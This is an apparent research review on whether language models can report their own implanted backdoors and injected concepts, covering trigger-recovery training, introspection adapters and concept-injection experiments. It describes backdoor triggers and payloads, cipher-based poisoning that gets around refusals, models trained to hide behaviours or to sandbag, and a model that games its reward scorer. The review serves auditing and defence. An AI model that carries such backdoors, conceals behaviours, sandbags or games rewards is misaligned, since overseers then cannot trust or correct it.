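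### Is this introspection?

Shen and colleagues write that their method encourages models to "introspectively reason about their own behaviors". Whether the models do so depends on where the successful guesses come from, because training can only reward phrases that someone or something has already proposed.

Searching for triggers does not require introspection by the model. Hughes and colleagues ranked a list of candidate tokens, to which they had added the planted trigger, by attack success rate. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. They also used three methods that construct candidates from scratch by following the model's internal calculations, but none ever found the trigger. Testing candidates is therefore easier than producing a list that includes the trigger.

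An outside model can also propose candidate triggers. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BadLLM-TG*, used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to look for backdoors in BERT, an older and much smaller model that they had trained to classify text. The larger model first read a sample of the training data, including the film review "a compelling yarn cf, but not quite a ripping one", and flagged abbreviations like "cf" as a possible pattern. It then inserted "cf" into a clean review, which flipped BERT's classification.

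This outsider had seen poisoned examples, so comparing it with Shen and colleagues' models is an imperfect test of feedback alone, although those models had also seen poisoned examples during training. When Zhang and colleagues removed the feedback, the attack success rate that remained after their defence rose on one dataset by only 8 percentage points for a rare-word trigger, compared with 44 to 71 points for a sentence, a style or a grammatical pattern. Seeing the examples may be most of what a model needs to identify a single odd word like SUDO.

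A model could also guess "sudo" from general knowledge. It is a well-known backdoor trigger and a common computer command for running a program with special permissions, so it is a reasonable guess for a phrase that bypasses safety rules. But the SUDO model and the coding model both scored zero before the special training, despite thousands of chances to name a famous trigger, which is evidence against simple guessing. The success with "ILoveAppleJuice" is stronger evidence, because no general knowledge of backdoors would lead a model to that phrase.

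In the run without the list, the model wrote "ILoveAppleJuice" 13 times. If the run used the standard settings, that was about one in every 600 of its roughly 8,000 guesses, which is rare but far more often than chance would produce. The model had already stored the phrase and could sometimes write it before the rewards had made doing so a habit.

Reversal training is the most likely reason. Reinforcement learning failed when Shen and colleagues tried it on a model that had been poisoned in the ordinary way but had no reversal training. This model had a backdoor, so it had a mechanism that recognised the trigger, and it could earn rewards for a correct guess. But it had never had to write the trigger. If the successful models had found their triggers by examining the mechanism, this one should have had a chance of doing the same.

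The failure is not conclusive, because reversal training may also teach a more general skill of reasoning from effects to causes, which a model might need before it can examine itself. Shen and colleagues also describe this test only briefly, for one trigger. Still, the simplest explanation of their results is that reversal training let the model recall the trigger as remembered text, and the rewards then taught it which remembered text to give as the answer.

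The backdoor affected the model's final answer through training, because the frozen copy's behaviour determined the rewards. But once a model has learned to reply "SUDO", it can do so without using any information about its current state, so it might keep giving that answer after the backdoor is removed. Shen and colleagues could have checked this by removing the backdoor and asking the model again. They did remove backdoors from poisoned models, using the triggers they had recovered, but afterwards measured only payload rates and general abilities.

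They also did not test whether the training had taught a skill beyond giving one answer. They rewarded each model for naming its own trigger and then asked it for the same trigger, with new requests in the question. A model that had learned to examine itself should be able to name a second trigger, implanted later, without further rewards. Tests of reporting adapters come closer to this, because researchers can attach the adapters to models with other implanted behaviours.

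### Other phrases that earned rewards

The coding model improved steadily instead of suddenly. Using their training records, Shen and colleagues traced this to the model repeatedly proposing phrases that were not the planted trigger but still led to insecure code. These phrases earned moderate rewards from early on, so the model always had something to learn from.

Some of these phrases may have been real substitutes for the trigger. Others may have had no effect and still earned reward, because the reward uses the attack success rate without subtracting how often the payload appears anyway. The coding model wrote insecure code 17.3% of the time with no trigger, so about 8% of phrases that do nothing would appear to succeed in at least four trials out of ten. The planted trigger, which succeeds 53.6% of the time, would succeed in four or fewer about 29% of the time. A single round of ten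 trials therefore doesn't reliably show which phrase is better, although repeated rounds would gradually separate them.

Shen and colleagues report that average rewards settled between 0.7 and 0.9. The planted trigger worked 53.6% of the time in the later test, and at that rate it could earn no more than 0.54 on average, even with a perfect score for brevity. Either the trigger worked better during training than in the later test, or the coding model had partly settled on phrases that worked better than the trigger.

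Substitutes are an even bigger problem when the trigger is a topic. In a Llama model with Hughes and colleagues' Joe Biden trigger, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set off the payload in up to 97% of cases. Rewarding the model for attack success would therefore not favor Biden's name over theirs. The model might report that its trigger is Barack Obama, which would be a useful warning but a poor description of the trigger it was trained on.

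For the denial-of-service model, by contrast, the score undervalues a good answer. The planted trigger was ten identical full stops, and after training the model named five. Five were enough to make it produce gibberish, but the answer overlapped with only half of the planted trigger, and the model's Awareness score was 0.549.

The reward favoured this shorter answer. If each full stop counts as one token and both versions always work, ten full stops earn 0.89 and five earn 0.95, so the model would have lost reward by naming the trigger in full. Its answer correctly identified what sets off its behaviour but gave only part of what the attacker planted.

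For defence, the first answer is often good enough. Shen and colleagues added the five most promising phrases from each model's list to requests, paired those requests with safe responses, and retrained the poisoned model on the pairs. The planted trigger of ten full stops then produced gibberish in 4.5% of cases, down from 100%. SUDO's attack success rate fell from 79.4% to 4.7%, but it stayed above 70% when the phrases came from a model given only reversal training. In the coding model, the rate of insecure code fell to zero both with and without the trigger. The method is therefore useful for repairing poisoned models, whether or not it involves introspection.

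### The missing unpoisoned twin

Shen and colleagues' 2025 paper compares each model with its own earlier stages and with other defences, but not with a model that received the same rewards and had no backdoor. Such a control would start from the same base model and go through the same fine-tuning, reversal training and reinforcement learning, but without the poisoned examples. Its guesses would still have to be tested on the frozen poisoned model, because it would have no backdoor of its own to set off. The control would therefore be guessing another model's trigger, with the same feedback the poisoned model received.

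Training a clean control is feasible. Hughes and colleagues trained one for every configuration in *ToxScreen*, using the same data without the poisoned examples.

One twin would not be enough, though, because leaving out the poisoned examples removes both the backdoor and every appearance of the trigger. If the poisoned model did better, either difference might be the reason. A second twin should therefore be trained on the trigger just as often but with normal responses, like the controls in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, and should also be trained to write the trigger during reversal training. The table compares these two proposed controls with the test that Shen and colleagues ran.

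| Model that proposes the phrases | Has it practised writing the trigger? | Does it have the backdoor? | If it learned to name the trigger, what would have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin without poisoned examples | No | No | General knowledge and rewards |
| Twin that saw the trigger with normal responses | Yes | No | A remembered phrase and rewards |
| Poisoned model without reversal training (tested; it failed) | No | Yes | The backdoor and rewards |

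The first twin would probably fail to find "ILoveAppleJuice" but might have some chance with SUDO. The second twin is harder to predict. If it learned to name the trigger as quickly as the poisoned model, the backdoor would have contributed nothing beyond the feedback from the frozen copy. If it took much longer or failed, that would suggest that having the backdoor helps a model find its trigger, and it would be the first real evidence in these experiments for introspective access.

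The researchers would need to repeat each run several times, since the speed of learning depends heavily on when the first lucky guess occurs. They would also do better to count how often each model writes the trigger before any rewards, when feedback cannot have taught either model the answer. A higher rate in the poisoned model would then have to come from what the poisoning had left in its weights. Even then, the poisoned model would have one advantage besides the backdoor itself, because its reversed examples link the trigger to harmful responses, whereas the twin's examples link it to normal ones. It would be better to ask for a phrase that sets off the payload but never appeared in the training data, since neither model could have memorised it.

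## Adapters that make a model report what it was trained to do

Reporting adapters avoid the main weakness of Shen and colleagues' test, in which a model could succeed by learning a single answer. Researchers train an adapter on many models whose implanted behaviours they know, then attach it to a model with a different behaviour. The adapter cannot have memorised that behaviour, so a correct description must come from the new model or from a good guess. These adapters now help models describe their payloads fairly well, but are much less successful with triggers.

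### The topic but not the code

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, asked about both in the same set of models. They made 4,760 versions of a small model, each of which brought up a particular topic when given a random three-digit code. One version brought basketball into its answers if the user's message started with "Your SEP code is 432" followed by more digits. When a message with this code asked whether language models are smart, the model compared them to NBA stars. With any other code, or none, it answered normally.

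The researchers then trained a reporting adapter on 4,660 of these versions to answer the question "What topic were you trained on?", without the code in the question. They tested it on the other 100, and another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. The average was 4.76 for versions of a Qwen model and 4.82 for versions of a Gemma model, compared with 1.21 and 1.12 without the adapter. The Qwen adapter did almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, although none of the models it was trained on had such a trigger.

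Goel and colleagues next trained an adapter on the same models to report the code instead of the topic. It got none of the 100 test codes right, and adapters for four other base models also got none right. There are 1,000 possible codes, so random guessing would get an average of 0.5 right in 500 attempts. Partial knowledge is also unlikely, because adapters that always knew one digit and guessed the other two would have got about five of the 500 right, with less than a 1% chance of getting none.

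Goel and colleagues offer an explanation for the difference, which they say is partly speculation. They compare the trigger to the input of a hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If a short program prints "yes" only when the hash of its input matches a stored value, anyone reading the program can see that it sometimes prints "yes", but not which input makes it do so. Similarly, a backdoored model might be able to produce a version of its payload without being able to work backwards to the trigger.

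Khilar's results suggest that the hashing analogy is too strong for some triggers. A well-hashed phrase would leave no readable trace in the weights, but "ledger" left a clear one. However, "ledger" is a distinctive word, whereas Goel's models had to read every code to tell the right one from the wrong ones, so all ten digits may have left similar traces. Khilar also compared each suspect model with several clean fine-tunes, which a model answering a question about itself cannot do.

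### Introspection adapters

Goel's adapters worked only on the kind of model they were trained on. The adapter for topics was almost useless on models trained on news stories, and vice versa. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy and colleagues extended the method to a larger base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and to 682 fine-tuned models in eight categories. Some models had constant habits, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context. Others changed their behavior only in response to a trigger, such as adding errors when asked to correct spelling. Most of the tests used one adapter, trained on six of the eight categories.

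At each training step, the researchers attach the reporting adapter, A, to a model with a known behaviour and ask a general question, such as whether it does anything unusual only on certain prompts. They then adjust A to make the correct description more likely:

loss(A) = −average of log P(correct description | question, base model + behaviour adapter + A)

Only A changes, and the same A has to produce different descriptions for different models, so it can do well only by using something that differs between them. To reduce the number of invented behaviours, the researchers then collect descriptions from models they had set aside and train A to prefer the accurate ones.

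The main test used AuditBench, a collection of 56 models trained to have worrying behaviours, such as subtly promoting Russia's interests, and not to disclose them. An AI investigator questioned each model with the help of a tool, then made ten guesses about its behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. It succeeded 59% of the time with the introspection adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that examines a model's internals. The adapter's lead is modest, and each success rate partly reflects the investigator's own questioning.

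Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on a model trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. The model had 52 habits for doing this. It reported 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without, but its reports never mentioned trying to get a higher score.

### The cipher that went unmentioned

A test on nine other models separated the payload from the trigger more clearly. Each model had learned a cipher from 20,000 harmless examples and had then been trained on 317 encrypted pairs of harmful requests and answers. The models behaved normally with plain text but complied with encrypted harmful requests, so encryption was the trigger and compliance was the payload. The attack is hard to spot in the training data, which contains only harmless text and apparent gibberish.

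The researchers asked each model a fixed set of questions with the adapter attached. Another language model condensed the replies into five predictions, and a judge checked whether any was correct. The procedure succeeded in 57.8% of runs, and at least once for seven of the nine models. With the adapter attached, the models disclosed that they no longer refused harmful requests, but they did not mention the cipher.

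Shenoy and colleagues did not find this surprising. The cipher names had appeared only in users' messages, and as in ordinary poisoning, the models were never trained to write those messages. This explains why the models didn't name the cipher, but they could still have said that they sometimes reply in code, because they were trained to write encrypted answers. Perhaps the adapter didn't help with this because none of the descriptions it was trained on involved anything similar.

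The 57.8% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the procedure would predict excessive compliance for a model that still refused harmful requests. Five predictions can cover many possibilities. In an example that the judge marked correct, one prediction was that the model followed instructions without objecting, and another was that it refused harmful requests, though inconsistently.

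The grading rules did not require an answer to name the trigger either. For most tests, the judge had to accept a description of the same kind of behaviour even if the details were wrong. In one worked example, a model sandbags (deliberately performs badly) on number theory, and "I sandbag on math problems" counts as correct. By the same standard, "I add spelling mistakes" would probably count for the model that adds them only when asked to correct spelling. The published success rates therefore don't show how often the adapter got a trigger right. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the same form of training, and its example of a good answer, "I became more likely to agree with the user's stated opinion", also contains no condition.

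When the adapter reported a condition, the condition could belong to a different model. Shenoy and colleagues attached the adapter to two models that the UK's AI Security Institute had trained to sandbag. About 33% of the answers claimed some kind of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for other misbehaving models. But a typical answer said that the model would get questions about current events wrong unless the user supplied a password, and passwords like this belonged to the models used to train the adapter. The researchers had no harmless model of the same kind as a control, so even the higher rate is only suggestive.

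False reports are common. When the researchers attached the adapter to the original Llama model, many of the behaviours it described were copied from the training set. The adapter had learned to describe an unusual behaviour, and often did so when there was none.

### An adapter for one suspect model

Kutsyk and Zieliński found that introspection adapters could be unpredictable. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, the published adapter worked every time for a model that inserted French phrases into its English answers, but never for one that switched completely to French. When they trained the first behaviour in again, using the same data but different fine-tuning settings, the adapter's success rate fell from 1.00 to 0.10. Its success seems to depend on how a behaviour is stored as well as on what the behaviour is.

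Their alternative, SAR (Stabilized Adapter for self-Report), is trained separately for each suspect model, using that model's own fine-tuning data. SAR tries to keep the model close to the internal state in which it shows the behaviour while it answers a question about itself. To find that state, the researchers run the model on prompts from its fine-tuning data, including prompts with the trigger, and on ordinary prompts. They record the activations at the end of each prompt, just before the model replies:

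behaviour direction = average activations on fine-tuning prompts − average activations on ordinary prompts

The training loss has three terms. The first trains the model on general questions about itself and unfinished answers such as "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual is that, in some replies, I". This discourages it from refusing or switching to another language. The second term moves the activations towards the behaviour direction as the model completes the answer. This can make the model perform the behaviour instead of describing it, for example by answering in French, so the third term keeps the activations within a range typical of plain English descriptions.

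SAR needed all three terms. In an experiment on the model that switches to French, the full method produced clear English reports of the behaviour in 16.6% of answers. The share fell to 4.8% without the second term and 5.2% without the third. Without the first, 498 of 500 answers were in French.

Kutsyk and Zieliński compared SAR with the published introspection adapter on seven hidden behaviours and one control model with none. They asked 100 questions five times each and counted a question as a hit if at least one of the five answers was correct. The average hit rate was 0.66 for SAR and 0.39 for the introspection adapter. Both averages include the control, where the "correct" report was that the model gives thorough answers. The control model scored 0.55 without any adapter.

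SAR also invented fewer behaviours. A language model judged that 29% of all SAR's answers described a distinctive but wrong behaviour, compared with 59% for the introspection adapter. Four people and two AI models then rechecked a sample. Correcting the estimates with their verdicts raised SAR's rate to 35% and left the introspection adapter's at 59%.

The raters' verdicts also gave corrected estimates of how many individual answers were right. Each row of the table rests on a small sample, so only the large differences mean much:

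| Trigger | Description that counted as correct | Correct answers with SAR | Correct answers with the introspection adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH, between vertical bars | Switches from English to French | 57% | 4% |
| A French phrase in the prompt | Inserts at least two French phrases | 30% | 100% |
| A personal aside in brackets | Formats answers like a computer terminal | 17% | 75% |
| A word-counting task | Phrases everything as a request for cooperation | 9% | 0% |
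| A request for a fish recipe | Gives harmful or unethical advice | 77% | 10% |

None of the descriptions in the second column includes the trigger. If the real trigger is SYNTH, a model could say that it switches to French when the user greets it in Spanish, and the answer would still count as correct. Kutsyk and Zieliński acknowledge that SAR recovers the behaviour and not the rule that controls it, and that reports with a correct payload often included a confabulated trigger with both adapters. Measuring the trigger sensitivity of the stated condition would show the mistake, because adding a Spanish greeting to the prompts would not make the model answer in French.

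### Does SAR supply the answer?

The behaviour direction comes partly from prompts that contain the trigger, so the researchers set off the backdoor themselves, record the state it produces, and train the adapter to recreate that state when somebody asks the model about itself. They don't give the model the answer in words. The recording stops before the model writes any French, and none of the general questions mention languages. But a model that has read SYNTH and is about to reply in French must already have some sign of French in its activations. If the adapter restores that state in the middle of the sentence "in some replies, I", the model's mention of French is not surprising.

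The ablation experiments support this interpretation. Kutsyk and Zieliński replaced the behaviour direction with a random one that had the same strength in each layer and the same relationships between layers. None of the 500 answers described the behaviour, so the useful information came from the direction itself. But the direction was not enough without a trained adapter. When the researchers only added it to the activations at question time, much as in concept injection, the model gave a clear report for at most 8% of the questions, compared with 89% for SAR.

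They also tested whether SAR was just repeating the training data. They saved the French-switching model at five points during fine-tuning and trained a separate SAR adapter for each. They used trigger sensitivity to measure how well the backdoor worked, with how French the replies were in place of the payload rate.

At the first two points, this sensitivity was 0.00 and 0.26, and the model gave a correct report for at most 8% of the questions. At the other three, sensitivity was at least 0.70, and the model gave a correct report for more than 50% of the questions. All five adapters used the same data, so an adapter that only repeated the data should have produced reports about French from the start, but correct reports became common only once the backdoor worked.

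This is good evidence that the reports depend on what the model has learned, though it comes from a single backdoor. It is weaker evidence that the model can access this information by itself, because the researchers extracted a new behaviour direction at each point. Before the backdoor works, reading SYNTH does not prepare the model to answer in French, so there is no such state to record. Once it works, the recorded state contains the payload and SAR can pass it on. The same sudden rise would appear if the model could access its backdoor only through the recorded state.

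A better control would use the behaviour direction from the poisoned model to train a SAR adapter for the unpoisoned base model. If the base model's answers also described switching to French, the direction would be supplying the answer regardless of how the model behaves. Otherwise, the poisoned weights would be contributing too. The fully trained model in the checkpoint test gave matching answers to 27% of the questions without any reporting adapter, which hints that the weights do contribute, although the judge sometimes gave credit to answers merely for being in French.

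Some of SAR's reports went beyond the examples in the training data. One model was trained only to give false answers to trivia questions, but it also gave false answers to other kinds of question under certain instructions. With SAR it said, "On some questions, I tend to say things that are not true." The judge counted 420 of 500 answers as general descriptions like this, though the raters' verdicts suggest about 110 to 150. These reports are useful to an auditor, but someone who read thousands of confidently wrong trivia answers might also suspect that the model would give false answers elsewhere. SAR helps even less with finding the trigger, because the auditor already has the training data and can search it for SYNTH.

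### One constant push

Research into how fine-tuning changes a model helps explain why models can report payloads more easily than triggers. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained models to consistently choose either the risky or the safe option, without labelling the options as such. Betley and colleagues had shown that a model trained on risky choices may then describe itself as a risk-taker. Wang's team looked at what the fine-tuning adapter added to the model's activations at different words, both in a training example and in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The additions lay along almost the same line every time, so fine-tuning had in effect added one constant vector to the model's activations.

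Adding a fixed push to the original model, without an adapter, also made it describe its attitude to risk correctly. For models trained to avoid risk, the words most closely associated with the push included "cautious" and "lowering". Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already has a representation of risk that it uses for many purposes. Strengthening this representation changes both the model's choices and its description of itself, so the model can describe its choices correctly without observing them. The report still depends causally on the state that drives the behaviour, which makes it a simple case of introspective access. It would not satisfy Singh and colleagues, because nothing in the model needs to represent the push itself.

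Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, found something similar for a model that writes insecure code and for models that try to make the user say a secret word, using the simplest kind of adapter (rank 1) in a single layer. The coding model described its behaviour correctly in 85% of answers, compared with 82% for a much larger adapter covering every layer. A constant push worked about as well. But the pushes for risk-taking and insecure code were unrelated to each other, and applying one to questions about the other produced correct descriptions in only 10% to 22% of answers. Each push therefore seems to produce a description of its own behaviour rather than a general ability to self-examine. None of these behaviours had a trigger.

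Reporting adapters can be almost as simple. Shenoy and colleagues found that a rank-1 adapter in one layer of Qwen3 achieved 69% of the full adapter's performance, and that adding a fixed vector to one layer's activations made correct reports about 2.4 times as frequent as they were without an adapter. They also looked inside a model trained to put a safety warning on every sentence. When they asked it about its behaviour without the adapter, words related to safety equipment became prominent in the middle layers but faded before the model produced its answer. With the adapter, those words reached the output.

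They concluded that the information was already in the model and that the adapter only helped bring it out. They did not claim that this was introspection in the strict sense, which would require self-knowledge that could not be derived from the model's training data. Singh and colleagues caution that a model may explain its own activations better than another model can only because it already works with numbers in that form, while the other model would have to translate them. The model with the safety warnings had no trigger, so the words in its middle layers are evidence only that payload information was present.

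If training pushes a model towards risk on every input, that push is still present when somebody asks the model about itself. It can make "risky" a more likely answer, just as it makes a risky choice more likely. But the state that produces a backdoor's payload normally appears only after the trigger, so if the question doesn't contain the trigger, little of that state may be present to influence the answer.

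Wang and colleagues complicate this distinction because they also trained a constant push that creates a backdoor. It made a model take risks only when a trigger was present, and it was almost perfectly accurate on new examples of the same kind. Their preliminary evidence suggests that the push changes which earlier parts of the text the model draws on when it answers, so that the model picks up a signal leading to the risky option only when the trigger is there.

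These models did worse than the original model when the researchers tested whether a model could report having a backdoor, although Betley and colleagues had reported better results with a similar test. Models fine-tuned with an ordinary adapter also did badly, so the constant push may not have caused the failure. But the failure makes sense if such a push works like an instruction to look for something, because it can then change what the model does with the trigger without making the model more likely to describe it.

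This doesn't explain how Goel's adapter could report topics hidden behind codes. One possible explanation is that a payload usually relies on abilities the model already had. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied models in which a trigger changes the language of the output. They identified the ten attention heads (the parts of a model that carry information between words) that mattered most for processing the trigger, and the ten that mattered most for the output language in normal use. Between three and six heads were on both lists, depending on the size of the model, so the backdoor partly used the same heads the model already used to choose a language.

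A reporting adapter might therefore be able to activate the model's existing machinery for French and make it mention French without the trigger. The code 432 has no equivalent machinery, because it meant nothing in particular before fine-tuning. Lasnier and colleagues did not study self-reports, so this connection is only a hypothesis. Shen and colleagues' models learned to name arbitrary phrases after reversal training and rewards, which is some evidence against it. Researchers could test whether adapters trained to report triggers do better when the trigger is a familiar subject, such as fish, than when it is a meaningless string. They would need to score the trigger separately from the payload and include unpoisoned models, because a familiar subject is also easier to guess.

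## Noticing an injected thought without knowing what it is

When a reporting adapter makes a model describe its behaviour, researchers can't easily tell which internal state the description depends on. In concept injection, they create the state themselves. They record the activations that go with a concept such as bread, then add them to the model's activations while it reads a question asking whether it notices anything about its own state. The text never mentions bread, so a person reading the conversation could only guess.

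Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, ran the first such tests on its Claude models. He asked a model to "Tell me about" each of 50 words and recorded its activations just before it replied:

concept vector = activations for "Tell me about bread" − average activations for the same request with other words

He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so in half of the trials. He asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. The injection began just before this question and continued while the model answered.

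Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected it at the best strength and at a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models never reported one. Explaining the experiment beforehand helped a great deal. When Lindsey only asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it was aware of the injected concept.

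Lindsey set four criteria for introspective awareness. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes (grounding). The model must not have worked out the answer by reading its own output (internality), and it must have registered the state internally before putting it into words (metacognitive representation). If an injection makes the word "love" more likely, a model asked what it is thinking about might answer "I am thinking about love" without having recognised anything. A yes-or-no question helps to rule this out, because making "love" more likely does not obviously make "yes" more likely. Lindsey considers this indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation and does not claim to have found the representation itself.

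Lindsey also tested two simpler explanations. Injections did not make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was "no". The model also didn't seem to claim detection as an excuse to mention the concept. When he invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still reported the injection in 18% of 50 trials. But even in a successful trial, he could verify only the detection and the name. Opus 4.1 called one injected pattern "overly intense", which he thinks may have been an embellishment.

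### Mostly apples

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model both detected the injection and named the concept. Lederman and Mahowald scored detection and naming separately in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They injected 821 concepts at many layers and strengths, running more than 60,000 trials on Qwen alone. Their percentages exclude incoherent answers, which strong injections often produce.

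Qwen reported an injection most often when it was made at layer 30, in 53.9% of trials. It named the right concept most often at layer 70, in 13.9% of trials. Llama's highest rates were 31.7% for reporting an injection and 12.9% for naming the concept. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, but 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of several per cent.

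Qwen named the wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of these guesses were "apple". Apple was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. When asked to name a word without any injection, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97%, so it may just be giving its default answer. Llama has no such default, and why it also guesses "apple" remains unexplained. Lederman and Mahowald concluded that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and that when they do name the right concept, it is because the injection makes them more likely to say the word.

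Part of this argument is weaker than it looks. Lederman and Mahowald reasoned that a model with some access to the content would make wrong guesses related to it, and they found no such relation. But they had told the language model grading the answers to accept related guesses as correct, such as "weather" for lightning or "animal" for deer, so few near misses could be counted as wrong. Still, exact answers and near misses together never exceeded 13.9%, so the models rarely reported even part of the content.

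### Imaginary hands and a president's cow

Injection barely changed the models' answers to most ordinary questions, but it made Qwen more likely to accept strange claims. With a strong injection at layer 30, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it could feel that it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

Lederman and Mahowald also showed Qwen a transcript in which a researcher asked another model about injected thoughts. Qwen had no evidence about the other model, yet for many choices of injection layer it reported a thought in that model as often as in itself. It reported thoughts in itself clearly more often only when the injections were fairly strong and at layers 20 to 35. At these layers, it also reported thoughts in itself more often than it made the claims about hands and the cow.

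An earlier version of the paper treated this gap as evidence of direct access. Lederman and Mahowald then found that an equally long prompt about Qwen itself lowered Qwen's detection rate about as much as the prompt about another model had. With a short prompt about another model, Qwen's false reports became much more common, although they were often still less common than its reports about itself. Lederman and Mahowald have lost confidence in their earlier interpretation.

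A model that answers "yes" when asked whether it detects an injected thought may have detected only that something is odd. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had done well on a version of Lindsey's test, often classified these trials as injections. Even when they could also answer that somebody had manipulated the text, they could not reliably tell these prompts from injections. If an injected state caused the "yes", the model still had some introspective access to that state, but it could not identify where the oddness came from.

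### Where the name comes from

In Lindsey's setup, the model acknowledges the instructions with "Ok." before the question about injected thoughts. Lederman and Mahowald replaced "Ok." with the concept they were about to inject, so that the model seemed to have said "Bread." for no reason. Without an injection, the models still reported nothing. With one, this priming raised Qwen's detection rate by at most 11.4 percentage points but its naming rate by up to 17.7, from 6.1% to 23.8% at layer 35. Naming improved more than detection at every layer in both models. A model that noticed something odd and looked for an explanation would find "Bread." in the conversation, which was the right answer. Maier's subjects settled on the twirling weight in a similar way, although their explanation was wrong.

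In another experiment, the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the question, before Qwen began to answer. Detection hardly changed. With injections at layer 50 and later, Qwen mentioned the concept much less often, which suggests that it had needed the continued injection to produce the word. At layers 20 to 40, stopping the injection made no significant difference to how often it mentioned the concept. This range includes the layers where Qwen's claims of detection are most credible, so the experiment is least informative about the most important cases.

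The timing of the answers fits the content-agnostic account better. With injections at layers 20 to 35, wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer. Correct guesses appeared after about 15 words at layer 20 and 43 words at layer 35. Qwen seems to say "apple" unless the injection has time to steer it toward another word. By the 43rd word, it could also have used clues in the text it had already written, which Lindsey's internality criterion does not count as introspection.

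Lederman and Mahowald compare their result to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, saying that both involve a real signal that something has happened, followed by an invented story about what it was. The comparison works better for the invented story than for the signal, because the shoppers who chose the right-most stockings had no sense that anything unusual had happened. Nisbett and Wilson also did not doubt that people can report mental content, which Qwen mostly fails to do.

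### Signs that some content gets through

If a model names an injected concept only because the injection makes the word more likely, it should name the concept about as often when nobody mentions injected thoughts. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Did I See It or Think It?* with models that process images as well as text. They showed each model a blank grey image and injected a concept while it answered. In one condition, they asked what it saw, whether they had injected a thought, and what the thought was. In the other, they asked what it saw and what word first came to mind.

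| Model | Reported an injection | Named the concept when asked about injected thoughts | Named it as the first word that came to mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7% | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 28.0% | 6.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7% | 0.7% | 21.3% |

Gemma's result is hard to explain by the push alone, because the same push rarely produced the word when the question was different. Gemma also reported an injection in only 3 of 972 trials without one. But another neutral comparison question might have brought out the injected concept more often. Lederman and Mahowald found that their Qwen model gave "apple" a 97% probability when told "Name a word", but 2.1% when asked for the first word that came to mind.

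Gemma's ability was also fragile. By a slightly more lenient measure, it succeeded in 34.7% of trials with the grey image but only 2.7% when the image showed an unrelated object. It never succeeded when Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked about the injection before asking about the image. Qwen3-VL-8B shows detection without naming even more clearly than the model with the apples.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) removed the injection before asking the model whether one had occurred. Traces of an injection can survive its removal because a model keeps some of the results of processing earlier text. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave "yes" a probability of only 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, these probabilities rose to 39.9% and 0.8%.

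The researchers then gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts and asked which they had injected. They read its answer from a layer just before the end, where the signal was stronger than in the final output. With the best of 24 prompts, the model correctly identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89%, but never "cats" or "bread". They also measured, in bits, how much information the answers gave about the injected concept, where 0 means none and 3.17 means the answer always identifies it. The best prompt gave 1.66 bits, and the prompt with the explanatory document gave 1.05.

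Lederman and Mahowald object that this result, which looks like access to content, could arise without the model recognising the injection's effects. Traces of "death" might make the model more likely to give the number beside "death", even if it has no awareness of an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. With the prompt that drew out the most information about the concept, the model detected injections no better than chance. Across all 24 prompts, detection and identification did tend to improve together in this model (a correlation of 0.68), but the correlation was not significant in either of two larger models.

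### Separate machinery for "that" and "what"

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the parts of Gemma3-27B that produce the reports. They found "gates", which promote the answer "no" by default, and "evidence carriers", which respond to injected patterns and suppress the gates, allowing the model to answer "yes". When the researchers restored the gates to their normal activity despite an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

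To test naming separately, the researchers started the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought", so that it only had to supply the concept. It named the concept correctly in 57.7% of trials with the gates suppressed and 46.2% with them restored. The damage to detection therefore left naming mostly intact, as one would expect if the two depend largely on different mechanisms.

Some evidence carriers respond to particular content, such as geological terms when the injected concept is granite, while others respond to general features of text, such as interjections. Information about the content therefore enters the detection mechanism, but the gates reduce it to a yes or no, so detection can depend on the content without enabling the model to identify it.

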